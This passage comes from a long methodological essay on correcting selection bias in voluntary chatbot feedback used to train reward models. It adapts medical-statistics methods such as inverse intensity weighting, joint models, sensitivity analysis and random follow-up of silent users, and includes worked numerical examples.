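These results are encouraging, but the users were simulated. They always acted on a liked answer and had a 50% chance of acting on a disliked one. The 50% figure makes no difference, because a disliked answer produces no copy either way. Wang and colleagues then hid a share of the likes at random. As described, this is an easier problem than the one that motivated the method, in which people copy good factual answers but hardly ever copy good conversation. UltraFeedback's scores also came from GPT-4, so on that dataset the reward models were recovering an AI model's judgements.

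A deeper problem is that copy rates don't separate how often people like a given kind of answer from how often those who like it copy it, because the rate is the product of the two. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of people like the answer and half of them copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but copy rates alone can't show whether they are. The method worked in the tests, perhaps because the models happened to divide the copy rate sensibly between liking and copying, but a developer would need some direct ratings to check whether they do so with real users.

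### When strength of feeling drives the reaction

ImplicitRM assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether the user acts is unrelated to whether the user likes the answer. Propensity weights based only on the text need the same assumption. It fails if people press a button because an answer delighted or infuriated them. For example, two users may get the same answer to the same prompt, and only the one it infuriated reacts.

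Suppose all 10,000 users in the earlier example look the same in the log. The rate model then gives them all the same rate, so the weights are equal and the negative share stays at 43%. Having records of every silent user doesn't help, because each row of the table below would produce the same 800 positive and 600 negative ratings.

| Users who are dissatisfied | Ratings per satisfied user | Ratings per dissatisfied user |
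|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 43% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The developer cannot tell from the totals which row is true, or even whether the ratings exaggerate or understate dissatisfaction. The same uncertainty applies to WildFeedback's complaints, though the first row seems more plausible for a chatbot that most people keep using. Researchers can try to reduce this uncertainty by using models with unmeasured causes, which add assumptions about how feeling and reaction are related.

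If delighted and furious users react equally often, the average rating may be about right even though people with mild views are missing from the feedback. A reward model trained on it would then predict that an answer divides people sharply when most of them hardly care. Some developers might want strong feelings to count for more because the people who have them have more at stake, which is a choice about what the model should estimate. Even then, button presses are a poor measure of how much someone cares, since a user who was badly hurt by an answer may close the window without reacting.

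### Where these weights are worth using

Inverse intensity weighting and propensity weighting carry over well when logged data can explain differences in who responds and when. A developer can see every answer it showed, to whom and when, whereas a hospital has no record of a patient's health between visits. If people rate coding answers more often than recipes, or rate more during their first week, weights can correct for it. These methods best suit thumbs ratings from a product whose developer also keeps records of users who don't rate. Copies need a method that allows for people liking an answer without copying it, so they should not be weighted as if every uncopied answer were a failure.

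The weights transfer poorly to the reactions that developers may most want to understand, such as anger at a bad answer or pleasure at flattery. In a clinic, the last recorded score often helps explain why a patient returned, but a chatbot user reacts to something that happened seconds ago, and the reaction is the only measurement of it. Low feedback rates add to the problem by making the weights large and unstable and by increasing the harm from any error in the rate model. So far, the evidence that such weights improve language models comes from simulated users, so a developer who tries them should test the result on people whose chance of being asked did not depend on how they felt.

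## Model being observed and preferring together, and bound what stays unknown

Weighting corrects only for causes of feedback that the developer has recorded. When an unrecorded trait makes people both more likely to react and more likely to prefer a certain answer, the developer has to make an assumption about that trait or show how much the result depends on it. Health researchers have developed methods for both. They also use a simpler method, treating the pattern of measurement itself as information.

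### The presence of a measurement as a predictor

Doctors in intensive care may order a bilirubin test when they are worried about a patient's liver. A model that predicts which patients will die can therefore use whether a doctor ordered the test as well as its result. Researchers add a variable that is 1 if the result is missing and 0 if it is present, and fill the gap with an estimated value. They can also add the number of tests in the first 24 hours. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on methods for using such information in clinical prediction, and 24 of them presented an indicator or summary of this kind. Two studies cited in the review found that much more elaborate models of repeated measurements predicted little better than simple summaries.

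A chatbot developer could use the same method to predict which subscribers will cancel, using whether each subscriber pressed a thumbs button last month as an input to the model. This works because the developer eventually learns whether each subscriber cancelled, including those who never rated anything.

Preferences are different because the missing values are in the outcome, whereas Sisk and colleagues' review covers only missing predictors. Every comparison used to train a reward model comes from someone who responded, so an indicator for responding would have the same value throughout the training data, and the model could not learn how responding relates to preference. A count of each user's past ratings does vary, and including it might improve predictions of the next ratings. But in the original running example, a model that predicted 61% support for the longer answer would forecast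 the next batch of responses correctly even though only 46% of users prefer that answer.

Even as a predictor, the presence of a measurement is reliable only while the reasons for measuring stay the same. Suppose 10% of subscribers rate an answer in a given month, and 20% of those raters cancel, compared with 5% of other subscribers. The overall cancellation rate is 6.5%. The developer then redesigns the app to ask everyone for a rating, and 60% of subscribers give one. A model trained on the old data now predicts that 14% will cancel, although nobody has become less satisfied.

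Hospitals risk the same failure when they introduce a prediction tool, because clinicians start recording its inputs more often. A feedback loop can also form when a high predicted risk leads clinicians to monitor a patient more closely, because the extra measurements can raise the prediction further. An app that asked for ratings whenever it expected a user to be unhappy would create a similar loop.

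### A trait that affects both visits and values

A *joint model* describes the observation process and the quantity of interest together, and links them through unmeasured traits of the person. The usual link is a *shared random effect*, a number for each person that nobody observes and that appears in both parts of the model. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed-effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, use these two equations:

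visit rate = baseline rate × exp(β × recorded traits + u)

value = α × recorded traits + γ × u + v + noise

Here u is the person's unexplained tendency to visit, and v is an unexplained difference in the value that is unrelated to visits. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the tendency to visit goes with the value. If γ is 0, visits don't help predict the value once the recorded traits are taken into account. The fitting procedure estimates the spread of u from how much visit rates vary among people with the same recorded traits, and γ from whether people who visit unusually often also have unusual values.

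Gasparini and colleagues simulated several patterns of visiting and tested the joint model on 1,000 datasets of 200 people for each pattern. In most patterns, a treatment raised both the visit rate and the value. They compared the joint model with inverse intensity weighting and with three versions of a standard mixed model, which gives each person their own average level but has no equation for visits.

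When u affected both visits and values, the joint model estimated the treatment's effect with little or no bias. The plain mixed model underestimated the effect, and weighting slightly overestimated it. Adjusting the mixed model for each person's total number of visits gave the worst results, because that number is a collider. Treated people visit more regardless of u, so a treated person with ten visits tends to have a lower u than an untreated person with ten visits. A lower u also means a lower value, which hides part of the treatment's benefit. This conflicts with the earlier advice that researchers should usually adjust for visits, although that advice mainly concerned diagnoses that doctors often fail to record.

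The joint model had an advantage in these tests because the data were generated from its own equations. When visits instead depended on treatment and the previous recorded value, every method except adjusting for total visits had little or no bias. When the researchers added a planned visit every year, the joint model and the plain mixed model both recovered the treatment effect, but the joint model's median estimate of γ was −0.7 and the true value was 3. A developer who mixes spontaneous ratings with scheduled surveys should therefore not rely on the estimated γ to judge whether the ratings are informative.

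Gasparini and colleagues also applied the methods to 239,468 kidney function results from 36,527 patients in England. Patients tested unusually often had worse kidney function, but four of the five methods, all except weighting, still gave similar results. Nobody knows the true values, so the agreement doesn't prove the four methods right.

In *Intercept Estimation of Semi-Parametric Joint Models in the Context of Longitudinal Data*, Ledesma and Pullenayegum (2025) explain that weighting allows visits to depend on earlier recorded outcomes but not on unmeasured traits, while the joint models they discuss allow for unmeasured traits but not for earlier outcomes. A user who rates answers partly because of temperament and partly because yesterday's answer was bad would violate the assumptions of both methods.

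### Separating the visit from the measurement

Gasparini and colleagues' model assumes that every visit yields a measurement. In the Michigan data, about half of the patients had visits but no glucose value. Du and colleagues therefore use three equations:

visit rate = η × exp(γ × recorded traits) × baseline rate

log odds that a visit yields a measurement = α × recorded traits

value = average level at that time + β × recorded traits + b + noise

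The unmeasured link is between η, a multiplier giving a person's visit rate relative to that of similar people, and b, the person's unexplained difference in the value. In the full model, b can also alter the effect of a recorded trait. Du and colleagues assume that η follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, with a mean of 1. They also assume that the expected value of b is θ × (η − 1), so it changes linearly with η.

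These assumptions let the model estimate b from a count of visits. For example, if patients' recorded traits predict four visits and the variance of η is 0.5, the best estimate of η for someone with n visits is (n + 2)/6. Someone with ten visits gets an estimate of 2, less than the raw ratio of 10/4 = 2.5, because the model treats part of the excess as chance. Someone with no visits gets 0.33. If θ is 12 mg/dL, the model predicts that glucose will be 12 mg/dL above the average for such patients in the person with ten visits, and 8 mg/dL below it in the person with none. For people who never came in, the glucose prediction comes entirely from extending the straight line.

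Du and colleagues simulated 500 datasets for each of several situations. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect of a binary exposure, such as carrying a genetic variant, on the blood value. The three-part model's assumptions are correct in the first row, but its equation for visits is wrong in the others.

| How visits arise | Plain mixed model | Joint model of visits and values | Three-part model |
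|---|---|---|---|
| As the three-part model assumes | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| From unmeasured traits, in a different form | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| From the previous value | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| When the current value is in the top fifth | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| From a mixture of patterns | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The three-part model was the least biased of these methods in every row, but it still had a large bias when values directly affected visits. This case is most like a user pressing thumbs-down because an answer was bad.

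A less biased estimate can also be less accurate. In the first row, the three-part model's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.36 across datasets, compared with 0.16 for the plain model, so its typical total error was larger (0.36 compared with 0.21). The spread shrinks as a dataset grows but the bias does not, so the three-part model would probably be more accurate with about five times as many patients.

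The Michigan data showed the same trade-off. Du and colleagues estimated how genetic variants affect glucose and compared the results with those of a large outside study. For one variant, the estimated effect on the logarithm of glucose was 0.030 in the outside study, 0.036 in the three-part model and 0.006 in the plain model. But the three-part model's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.014 to 0.086, so its estimate alone would not have shown that the variant had any effect. For three of the five variants, the three-part model's estimates were also close to the outside figures.

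### From blood glucose to preferences

The three-part structure suits sessions, ratings and preferences, but its unmeasured link connects preference to how often people have sessions. Most developers need a link between preference and whether a user rates an answer. They already know how often each current user has sessions, but they can't see why one user rates an answer and another with the same history does not. In Du and colleagues' model, whether a visit yields a measurement depends only on recorded traits that stay fixed over time. Du and colleagues suggest extending the model so that shared random effects and changing circumstances can affect this step too.

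Such an extension could represent a user who is generally quick to complain, but not a usually quiet user who reacts to one infuriating answer, because a random effect of this kind describes a lasting trait.

Another difficulty is that a comparison records only which answer won, whereas Du and colleagues model a continuous value, to which an unmeasured trait adds a certain amount. In a comparison, a trait's effect on the probability of choosing an answer depends on how close the choice already was. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study models in which a person's liking for one answer can be related to their liking for another. They prove that pairwise comparisons are not enough to learn these relations, but that asking people to pick the best of three answers is. In these models, the chance of choosing A over B depends on the average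 gap in liking divided by how much that gap varies, so a small gap that hardly varies can give the same chance as a large gap that varies a lot. Linking several comparisons to the same user would help, but most users supply very few.

Prompts also change. A glucose test measures the same substance each time, but a user may rate a poem on Monday and an answer to a tax question on Tuesday. The developer would have to describe both by shared features, such as length or bluntness, and assume that the user's taste for each feature carries over.

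Many joint models also don't estimate the average level, which may be the number a developer wants most. The estimation method that Du and colleagues build on cancels it out, so a developer can learn whether older users like long answers more than younger users do, but not what share of all users like them. Ledesma and Pullenayegum added an estimate of the average to a related model for counts, such as the number of new tumours. In simulations, their method recovered the average for two of three patterns over time but failed for the third, which rose and fell rapidly.

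Computing time is another obstacle. Du and colleagues' method took about 16 seconds on average, but their version of the shared random effect model took 33 minutes. Those programs estimate a few dozen coefficients, whereas a reward model has millions or billions. A developer could approximate a random effect by training a short list of numbers for each user alongside the reward model. For a user with one rating or none, those numbers would come almost entirely from the assumed distribution, and no one can use the ratings to check whether that distribution is right for people who never rate.

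No published reward model appears to include an unmeasured personal trait that affects both whether someone responds and what they prefer. Wang and colleagues' ImplicitRM estimates responding and preference together but has no term for the person.

### Two counts and three unknowns

The closest attempt for chatbots estimates how good a system's answers are, without training a reward model. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from the fact that thumbs ratings supply two numbers for each topic, the share of answers with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down. If q is the share of answers that users find satisfactory, then

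thumbs-up share = q × response probability of satisfied users

thumbs-down share = (1 − q) × response probability of dissatisfied users

These two equations contain three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit the ratings equally well. More data would make the two shares more precise but would not add a third equation.

The Cisco researchers tested several ways of choosing among the combinations. They took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, grouped the prompts by topic, and dropped about half of the answers because their prompts fit no topic. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied, with the ratio varying by topic. The true share of good answers was 62%.

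| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26% | not calculated |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% | not calculated |
| Joint model with the same response probabilities for all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Joint model with weak assumptions about each topic | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Joint model with informed assumptions about each topic | 55% | 38% to 72% |

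The informed assumptions were that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with wide uncertainty in both. When the researchers varied the strength of selection, this method's estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, it was off by 12.5 points, compared with only 2.5 for the raw share, because the method corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

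How well a model fit the feedback did not show whether its estimate was accurate. One model was built on the assumption that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often within each topic. It predicted feedback from topics left out of the fitting about as well as the informed model did, but its estimate was 26 points away from the true share. A developer therefore can't choose between such models by testing them on more ratings from the same users.

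Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the response ratio from a product's own dashboard. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, they assume that about half of all answers are good, which makes the ratio 2. But this assumption largely determines the result, because putting a ratio of 2 back into the equations returns a quality of 50%. If 80% of the answers were good, the same rates would imply a ratio of 8. They reply that any quality between 30% and 70% implies a ratio between 0.9 and 4.7, and that their wide margins allow for this. That is a fair defence of the wide interval, but the central estimate still leans towards the quality the developer first assumed.

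### How large would the difference have to be?

A *sensitivity analysis* recalculates a result under a range of assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. The running example has so far assumed that light users respond at the same rate whatever they prefer. Suppose instead that light users who prefer the longer answer respond 2.25 times as often as other light users, at 1.5% compared with 0.67%.

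The developer still gets 80 responses from light users, but 48 of them (60%) favour the longer answer, compared with 40% of all light users. Heavy users respond as before, with 70% favouring the longer answer. Weighting by frequency of use now gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 60%, or 62%, while the true figure is still 46%.

Let k be the response probability of light users who prefer the longer answer divided by that of other light users. Then

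observed odds = k × true odds

so the developer can divide the observed odds of 60/40, or 1.5, by any value of k that seems plausible. The last column gives the score of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one in a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the corrected share.

| Assumed k | Corrected odds among light users | Light users preferring the longer answer | All users preferring it | Difference in score |
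|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 2.25 | 0.67 | 40% | 46% | −0.16 |

The majority changes when 45% of light users prefer the longer answer. Their odds of preferring it are then 0.82, and k is 1.5/0.82, or about 1.83. The developer can then consider whether light users who like long answers could be nearly twice as likely to respond as those who don't. The majority for the longer answer is fairly safe if that seems far-fetched, but if it seems plausible, the responses don't settle which answer most users prefer.

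Some assumption about k is unavoidable. Of the 10,000 users, 188 are known to prefer the longer answer and 92 the shorter one. Without any assumption about the other 9,720, the share who prefer the longer answer could be anywhere from 1.9% to 99.1%.

The turning point of 1.83 is uncertain. With 80 responses from light users, the 95% margin of error around their 60% is about 11 points, which puts the turning point between about 1.2 and 3. The turning point also depends on heavy users responding equally often whatever they prefer. If the same k applied to them, it would fall to about 1.64. A developer should therefore report a range for the turning point and vary k separately for groups that may behave differently.

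### Sensitivity analysis in clinical trials

Medical researchers have developed the same idea for trials in which patients come in at irregular times. *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022) compares patients assessed at a given time with unassessed patients who have the same recorded history. It assumes that multiplying the assessed patients' outcome distribution by exp(αy) at each outcome y, then rescaling, gives the distribution for the unassessed patients. A positive α means that unassessed patients tend to have higher outcomes. If α is 0, the recorded history explains all of the selection, as weighting assumes.

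*Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended that method from continuous outcomes to counts and yes-or-no outcomes, which makes it directly relevant to comparisons. For a yes-or-no outcome, the paper's equations imply that patients whose outcome is yes are assessed exp(−α) times as often as otherwise similar patients whose outcome is no. This ratio is the k of the chatbot example, and a k of 2.25 corresponds to an α of −0.81. The method also uses the recorded history to weight observations and predict missing outcomes, so a developer could account for topic and past behaviour first and apply k only to the selection that remains.

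In *SensIAT*, Redd, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe an R package for the trial version that lets researchers assume a different α for each treatment group. This matters because selection can cancel out when it is equally strong in both groups, but unequal selection can distort the comparison. These methods are new to medicine, and *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* (2023) found very little research on sensitivity analysis for irregular visits, particularly outside clinical trials.

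### Choosing a plausible range for k

Most people have no intuition about α or k, so Gao and colleagues propose that researchers state the lowest and highest average outcomes they find believable, then work out which values of α produce them. If a developer were sure that between 35% and 60% of light users prefer the longer answer, k would have to lie between 1 and 2.8.

The proposal is less useful to a developer than to researchers running a trial, who can use plausible limits on the average outcome in each group to learn something about the treatment effect. A developer who only wants to know the share of users with a preference would put in limits on that share and get the same limits back. The developer benefits when it applies the resulting k to other questions that it knows less about.

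Evidence from a question with a known answer is better. Chooi corrected the 2024 election survey this way, using the correlation from 2016. A developer could follow up a random sample of silent users on a few questions, calculate k for each, and see how much it varies. If k were between 1.2 and 1.6 for several questions about style, a turning point of 1.83 for another style question would be reassuring. Those values would be weak evidence about k for questions on politics or flattery, where people may have stronger feelings.

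Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing the corrected estimate with a small set of answers whose quality people have judged directly. This comparison can reveal an error in k only if the judges share the users' standards. If experts approved of an answer that light users find tedious, their judgments would lead the developer towards the wrong value of k.

Morandi and Viswanathan also expect response ratios to carry over to new models as long as the rating buttons stay the same. That seems optimistic, because each new model changes what users complain about. The developer should measure k again after major updates as well as interface changes.

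### What a developer can use now

Of these methods, sensitivity analysis carries over most easily. It needs no random effects or much computation, works with yes-or-no choices, and makes explicit the assumption that joint models build into their distributions. A developer can start with a few contested traits, such as length, flattery and willingness to refuse, and find the value of k at which each majority reverses. If that value is close to 1 for some trait, the developer could train one reward model on feedback corrected for k = 1 and another on feedback corrected for a larger plausible value. If the two lead to noticeably different chatbots, more feedback from the same volunteers will not show which one users would prefer.

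Joint models are worth trying on a narrower problem, where many identified users each rate the same kind of answer repeatedly on a numerical scale. An internal tool with a stable group of users might qualify. Even there, the developer should request some ratings on a fixed schedule, because planned visits protected the simple methods in Gasparini and colleagues' simulations more than adjusting for the number of visits did.

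## Collect feedback from people who would otherwise be missing

Planned visits help protect an analysis from selection bias because the researcher sets the date before anyone knows how the patient will feel, so a patient who attends is no more likely to be measured on a bad day than on a good one. A missed appointment also leaves a gap in the record, whereas nothing is recorded when a patient doesn't seek unscheduled care.

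Correcting for irregular visits afterwards is harder because the researcher has to work out why people came, and the result can depend on the answer. *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data* describes a trial of ways to reduce homelessness, in which people who were homeless more often tended to visit more. An analysis that ignored this found that people with a case manager had 0.71% more days homeless than people with standard care, but adjusting for visits changed the result to 1.64% fewer.

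### What medical researchers report about visit times

Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, reviewed 44 studies that followed patients through ordinary care. Only two examined what predicted when patients visited. In 38 of the 44 (86%), a reader could not tell whether visit times were related to the outcome. In the other six, visit times were related to the outcome, but only one of those studies used a method designed for the problem, inverse intensity weighting. These six may not be typical, because they reported enough for the reviewers to notice the link. But patients usually come in more often when they are unwell, so the reviewers suspect that many of the other studies had the same problem.

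Some researchers average each patient's measurements over a year so that frequent visitors don't dominate the data. Farzanfar and colleagues point out that this gives every patient equal weight but still overstates illness, because each average comes mostly from days when the patient was unwell. A developer who gives every user equal weight similarly overstates dissatisfaction if users mainly rate the answers that annoyed them.

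The reviewers recommend fixing visit times in advance where possible, though they concede that extra visits would make many studies much more expensive. Researchers who already have their data should describe how much visits vary, check what predicts them, and use a suitable correction if those predictors also affect the outcome. A chatbot developer has less reason to rely on correction, because showing a question on a screen costs far less than a clinic appointment.

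### Ask at randomly chosen sessions

The closest equivalent of a planned visit is a request triggered by a random draw. Suppose the developer selects 1% of sessions before they begin and asks the user in each one to choose between two answers. The draw must not depend on anything the user does, such as retrying or copying an answer. The request should also come early, because one at the end would miss people who had already given up.

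In the running example, heavy users have five sessions a week and light users have one, for a total of 18,000 sessions a week. The draw selects about 100 sessions from heavy users and 80 from light users. If everyone answers, 102 of the 180 choose the longer answer, or 57%, which is the correct figure if every session counts equally. To count every person equally, the developer gives each heavy user's response a weight of 1/5, which gives 46%. The developer can calculate these weights from session counts alone, whereas weighting volunteers' responses requires a model of why people respond.

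The main burden on users is the interruption, which can be small. At 1%, a light user would see a request about once every two years and a heavy user two or three times a year. With a million users in the same proportions, the developer could still receive up to 18,000 answers a week. But users can dismiss the request, and people who have left the service never see it.

### Follow up a random sample of silent users

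Health researchers sometimes draw a random sample of the people whose data are missing and make a special effort to obtain those data. Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Double sampling for informatively missing data*, recommend planning for this at the start of a study. Researchers have much more control over whom they follow up than over who appears in a health record.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, used this design in Zambia, where clinics had lost touch with 28,111 of 165,464 patients. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892, making at least three attempts by phone or in person. They found out whether 2,163 of them (75%) were alive or dead. When the traced patients' outcomes were used to represent those of all the lost patients, estimated two-year mortality rose from 1.9% to 7.0%.

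A developer can do the same with the original 280 volunteers, 172 of whom preferred the longer answer. Suppose it draws 400 of the 9,720 silent users at random and all of them answer. About 182 will prefer the longer answer, or 45.6%. Each volunteer counts as one person, while each of the 400 stands for about 24 silent users:

(172 + 9,720 × 0.456) / 10,000 = 46%

The margin of error is about 5 points. The calculation doesn't use the difference between heavy and light users, or any assumption about why the volunteers responded. It would also give 46% in the later version of the example, where light users who liked long answers were 2.25 times as likely to volunteer and weighting by frequency of use gave 62%.

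The follow-up answers must have the right weight. Adding the 400 to the 280 without weighting them would put support for the longer answer at 52%, which is still a false majority. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* shows how much weighting can matter. In a Kenyan HIV programme, adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised estimated one-year mortality from 1.7% to 2.8%. Adjusting for the lost patients nobody had located raised it to 9.2%.

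### If half of them refuse

The Kenyan workers looked for 1,143 patients and learned what had happened to only 621. Developers face a harder task because they can learn a user's preference only from that user, whereas relatives can report a patient's death. The table shows what could happen if the developer approaches 400 silent users.

| Who answers | Estimated share preferring the longer answer | Margin of error |
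|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 46% | 5 points |
| Half, regardless of preference | 46% | 7 points |
| 60% of those who prefer the longer answer, 40% of the others | 56% | 7 points |

In the last row, about half refuse and the majority is wrong again. If the developer assumes nothing about the refusers, the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 78%, before allowing for sampling error. That is narrower than the range of roughly 2% to 99% without follow-up, but the developer still can't tell which answer most users prefer.

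A 50% response rate may be optimistic. In *Experience and expectations of patients on weight loss*, 14.2% of patients chosen at random from health records completed a posted questionnaire. *Greater perceived stress and lower self-regulation associated with substance use behaviors*, a study of American ambulance workers, reports that response rates among healthcare professionals are typically 10% to 15%. A single question inside an app takes less effort to answer and may get a higher response rate. At 14.2%, though, 400 requests would bring about 57 answers, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Sending more requests would narrow that margin but would not remove the bias from nonresponse.

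Follow-up also has a drawback when it turns out to be unnecessary. In simulations for the published version of *Double Sampling for Informatively Missing Data*, about 80% of patients had missing outcomes, and the researchers followed up about 11% of these patients, all successfully. They analysed the combined data in two ways. One used the followed-up patients to represent everyone with missing outcomes, and the other still assumed that the outcomes were missing at random.

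When that assumption was badly wrong, the first analysis had almost no bias, while the second was off by about 20% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 45% of the time. When the assumption was right, the second had half the variance of the first. Using a test of the assumption to pick the analysis gave intervals that were too narrow, so a developer should choose the analysis before seeing the answers.

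### Pay people for their time

Paying people gets more of them to answer, but the extra respondents may not be the kind of people who were missing. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults and randomly varied the payment it offered. Official records showed how everyone invited was faring in the labour market, including those who never replied.

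Higher payments raised participation but worsened the bias, because the people they brought in differed from non-participants even more than the other participants did. Adjusting for recorded traits did little to reduce it. Some non-participants had seen the invitation and found the payment too low, while others had never seen it. These two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so payments and reminders had opposite effects on the sample.

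This makes it risky to extrapolate from people who answer late to people who never answer. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a correction that extrapolates in this way and needs less data than the Norwegian researchers' own method. It in effect treats reluctance as a single scale, but a user who never opens messages and one who reads the request and declines may not belong on the same one.

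Randomly varying how much people are paid can help test for selection. If groups offered different amounts respond at different rates and also give different answers, selection is the likely reason, provided the money itself doesn't change what people say. The test needs a large sample, because with 100 answers from each of two groups, their preferences would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance.

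### Recruit by quota, and beyond the product

Quotas set how many people to recruit from each group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard quotas were to fill for Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Half of the raters completed at least 26 conversations. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, ten minutes from each of 400 people would cost about $1,900 to $6,000, far less than the $500,000 Lambert gives for a smaller contract with a data company.

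Meta asked its supplier to recruit raters who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender and education, and the national population on ethnicity where figures existed. The supplier could usually invite the right mix of people, but not all of them did the work. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and they made up only 4% of Indian raters and 12% of American ones. Everyone also needed some English, because the instructions and the written explanations of choices were in English.

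The researchers held a second round of recruitment for underrepresented groups. They then used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies, as the sortition panels did, to select 2,215 raters who roughly matched their targets on age, gender and ethnicity. The selection barely changed the mix of education. Among American raters, the share who had at least completed a post-secondary course fell from 77.1% to 76.5%.

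No quota among users can represent people who don't use the product. To reach them, a developer needs an outside list, such as postal addresses. In the running example, 30% of the 30,000 adults who don't use the chatbot prefer the longer answer. If 400 of them responded, the developer could combine the result with the follow-up of users and estimate that 34% of all adults prefer it, plus or minus about 4 points. But people who never use a chatbot would be judging answers to questions they didn't ask, and many may have no settled view.

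### Songs that people chose to rate

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, compared voluntary and requested ratings collected in 2006 from Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could give songs one to five stars. For the requested ratings, listeners rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The voluntary ratings came from 5,400 of the same listeners. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both voluntarily and on request, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference therefore came mainly from which songs people rated, not from being asked.

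Listeners were about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give one star. Yet most said that they rated songs they hated "very often". They probably seldom heard songs they hated, because they could steer their station towards music they liked. Selection affected both which songs reached a listener and which of those the listener rated.

The random ratings also made the voluntary ones more useful. Marlin and colleagues used random ratings from 400 listeners to estimate how the chance of rating a song depends on how much the listener likes it. They built these estimates into a model trained on about 218,000 voluntary ratings from other listeners, which cut its average error on random songs from 1.21 stars to 0.71. The model did much worse when training also adjusted the estimates. However, only the songs were sampled at random, because the listeners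 had joined the study by clicking a link.

### When the missing thing is an answer

Recruiting the right people isn't enough if the reply they want isn't among the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply offered is secular, even a perfect random sample can't show how many people would prefer a religious one. Positivity fails because the religious reply has no chance of being shown, just as it fails when some people have no chance of taking part, and weighting can't fix it.

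To measure what people want, the researchers surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 in each of the five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips, with four answers to each. One answer was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most prompts concerned either traditional versus secular values, or security versus self-expression.

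People within every country disagreed widely. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. Differences between countries were small on these prompts, so recruiting raters from more countries would not have revealed the disagreement unless the models' answers were also more varied.

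The 41% is a rough figure. Each person's position on each pair of values is estimated from about seven prompts, so some of the spread is due to chance. The main analysis also left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer.

Developers usually generate the answers for a comparison independently. Sets of four made this way included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. When the researchers instead told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

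They then tested whether a model could learn each value from the resulting comparisons. An AI judge picked the answer that best expressed the value, and the researchers tuned a model on its choices. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tuned with direct preference optimisation. Each percentage is how often the judge preferred the tuned model to the original, so 50% means no change.

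| Value to learn | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The 21-model column uses the original answers from PRISM, whose recruiters had worked hard to find varied people. Across four tuning methods and two model sizes, varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons.

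No people judged the answers in this experiment. This matters less because the same judge chose the training answers and assessed the results, so the test still shows whether a model could learn the judge's preferences. A more serious limitation is that the instruction called for diverse values and the test measured values, so the gain may be smaller for preferences about length or tone. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem.

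Community Alignment uses varied answers throughout, but keeps one ordinary answer among the four at the start of each conversation. A developer can therefore check how often people prefer what the model would have written anyway.

### Intrusion, privacy and answers given on request

A developer can keep random requests rare, but following up means asking people again after they ignored a request. Some will resent it, and if the developer respects refusals, feedback from those who refuse will stay missing. The developer should not follow up with users who have opted out of training unless they consent, so it should report them as a missing group.

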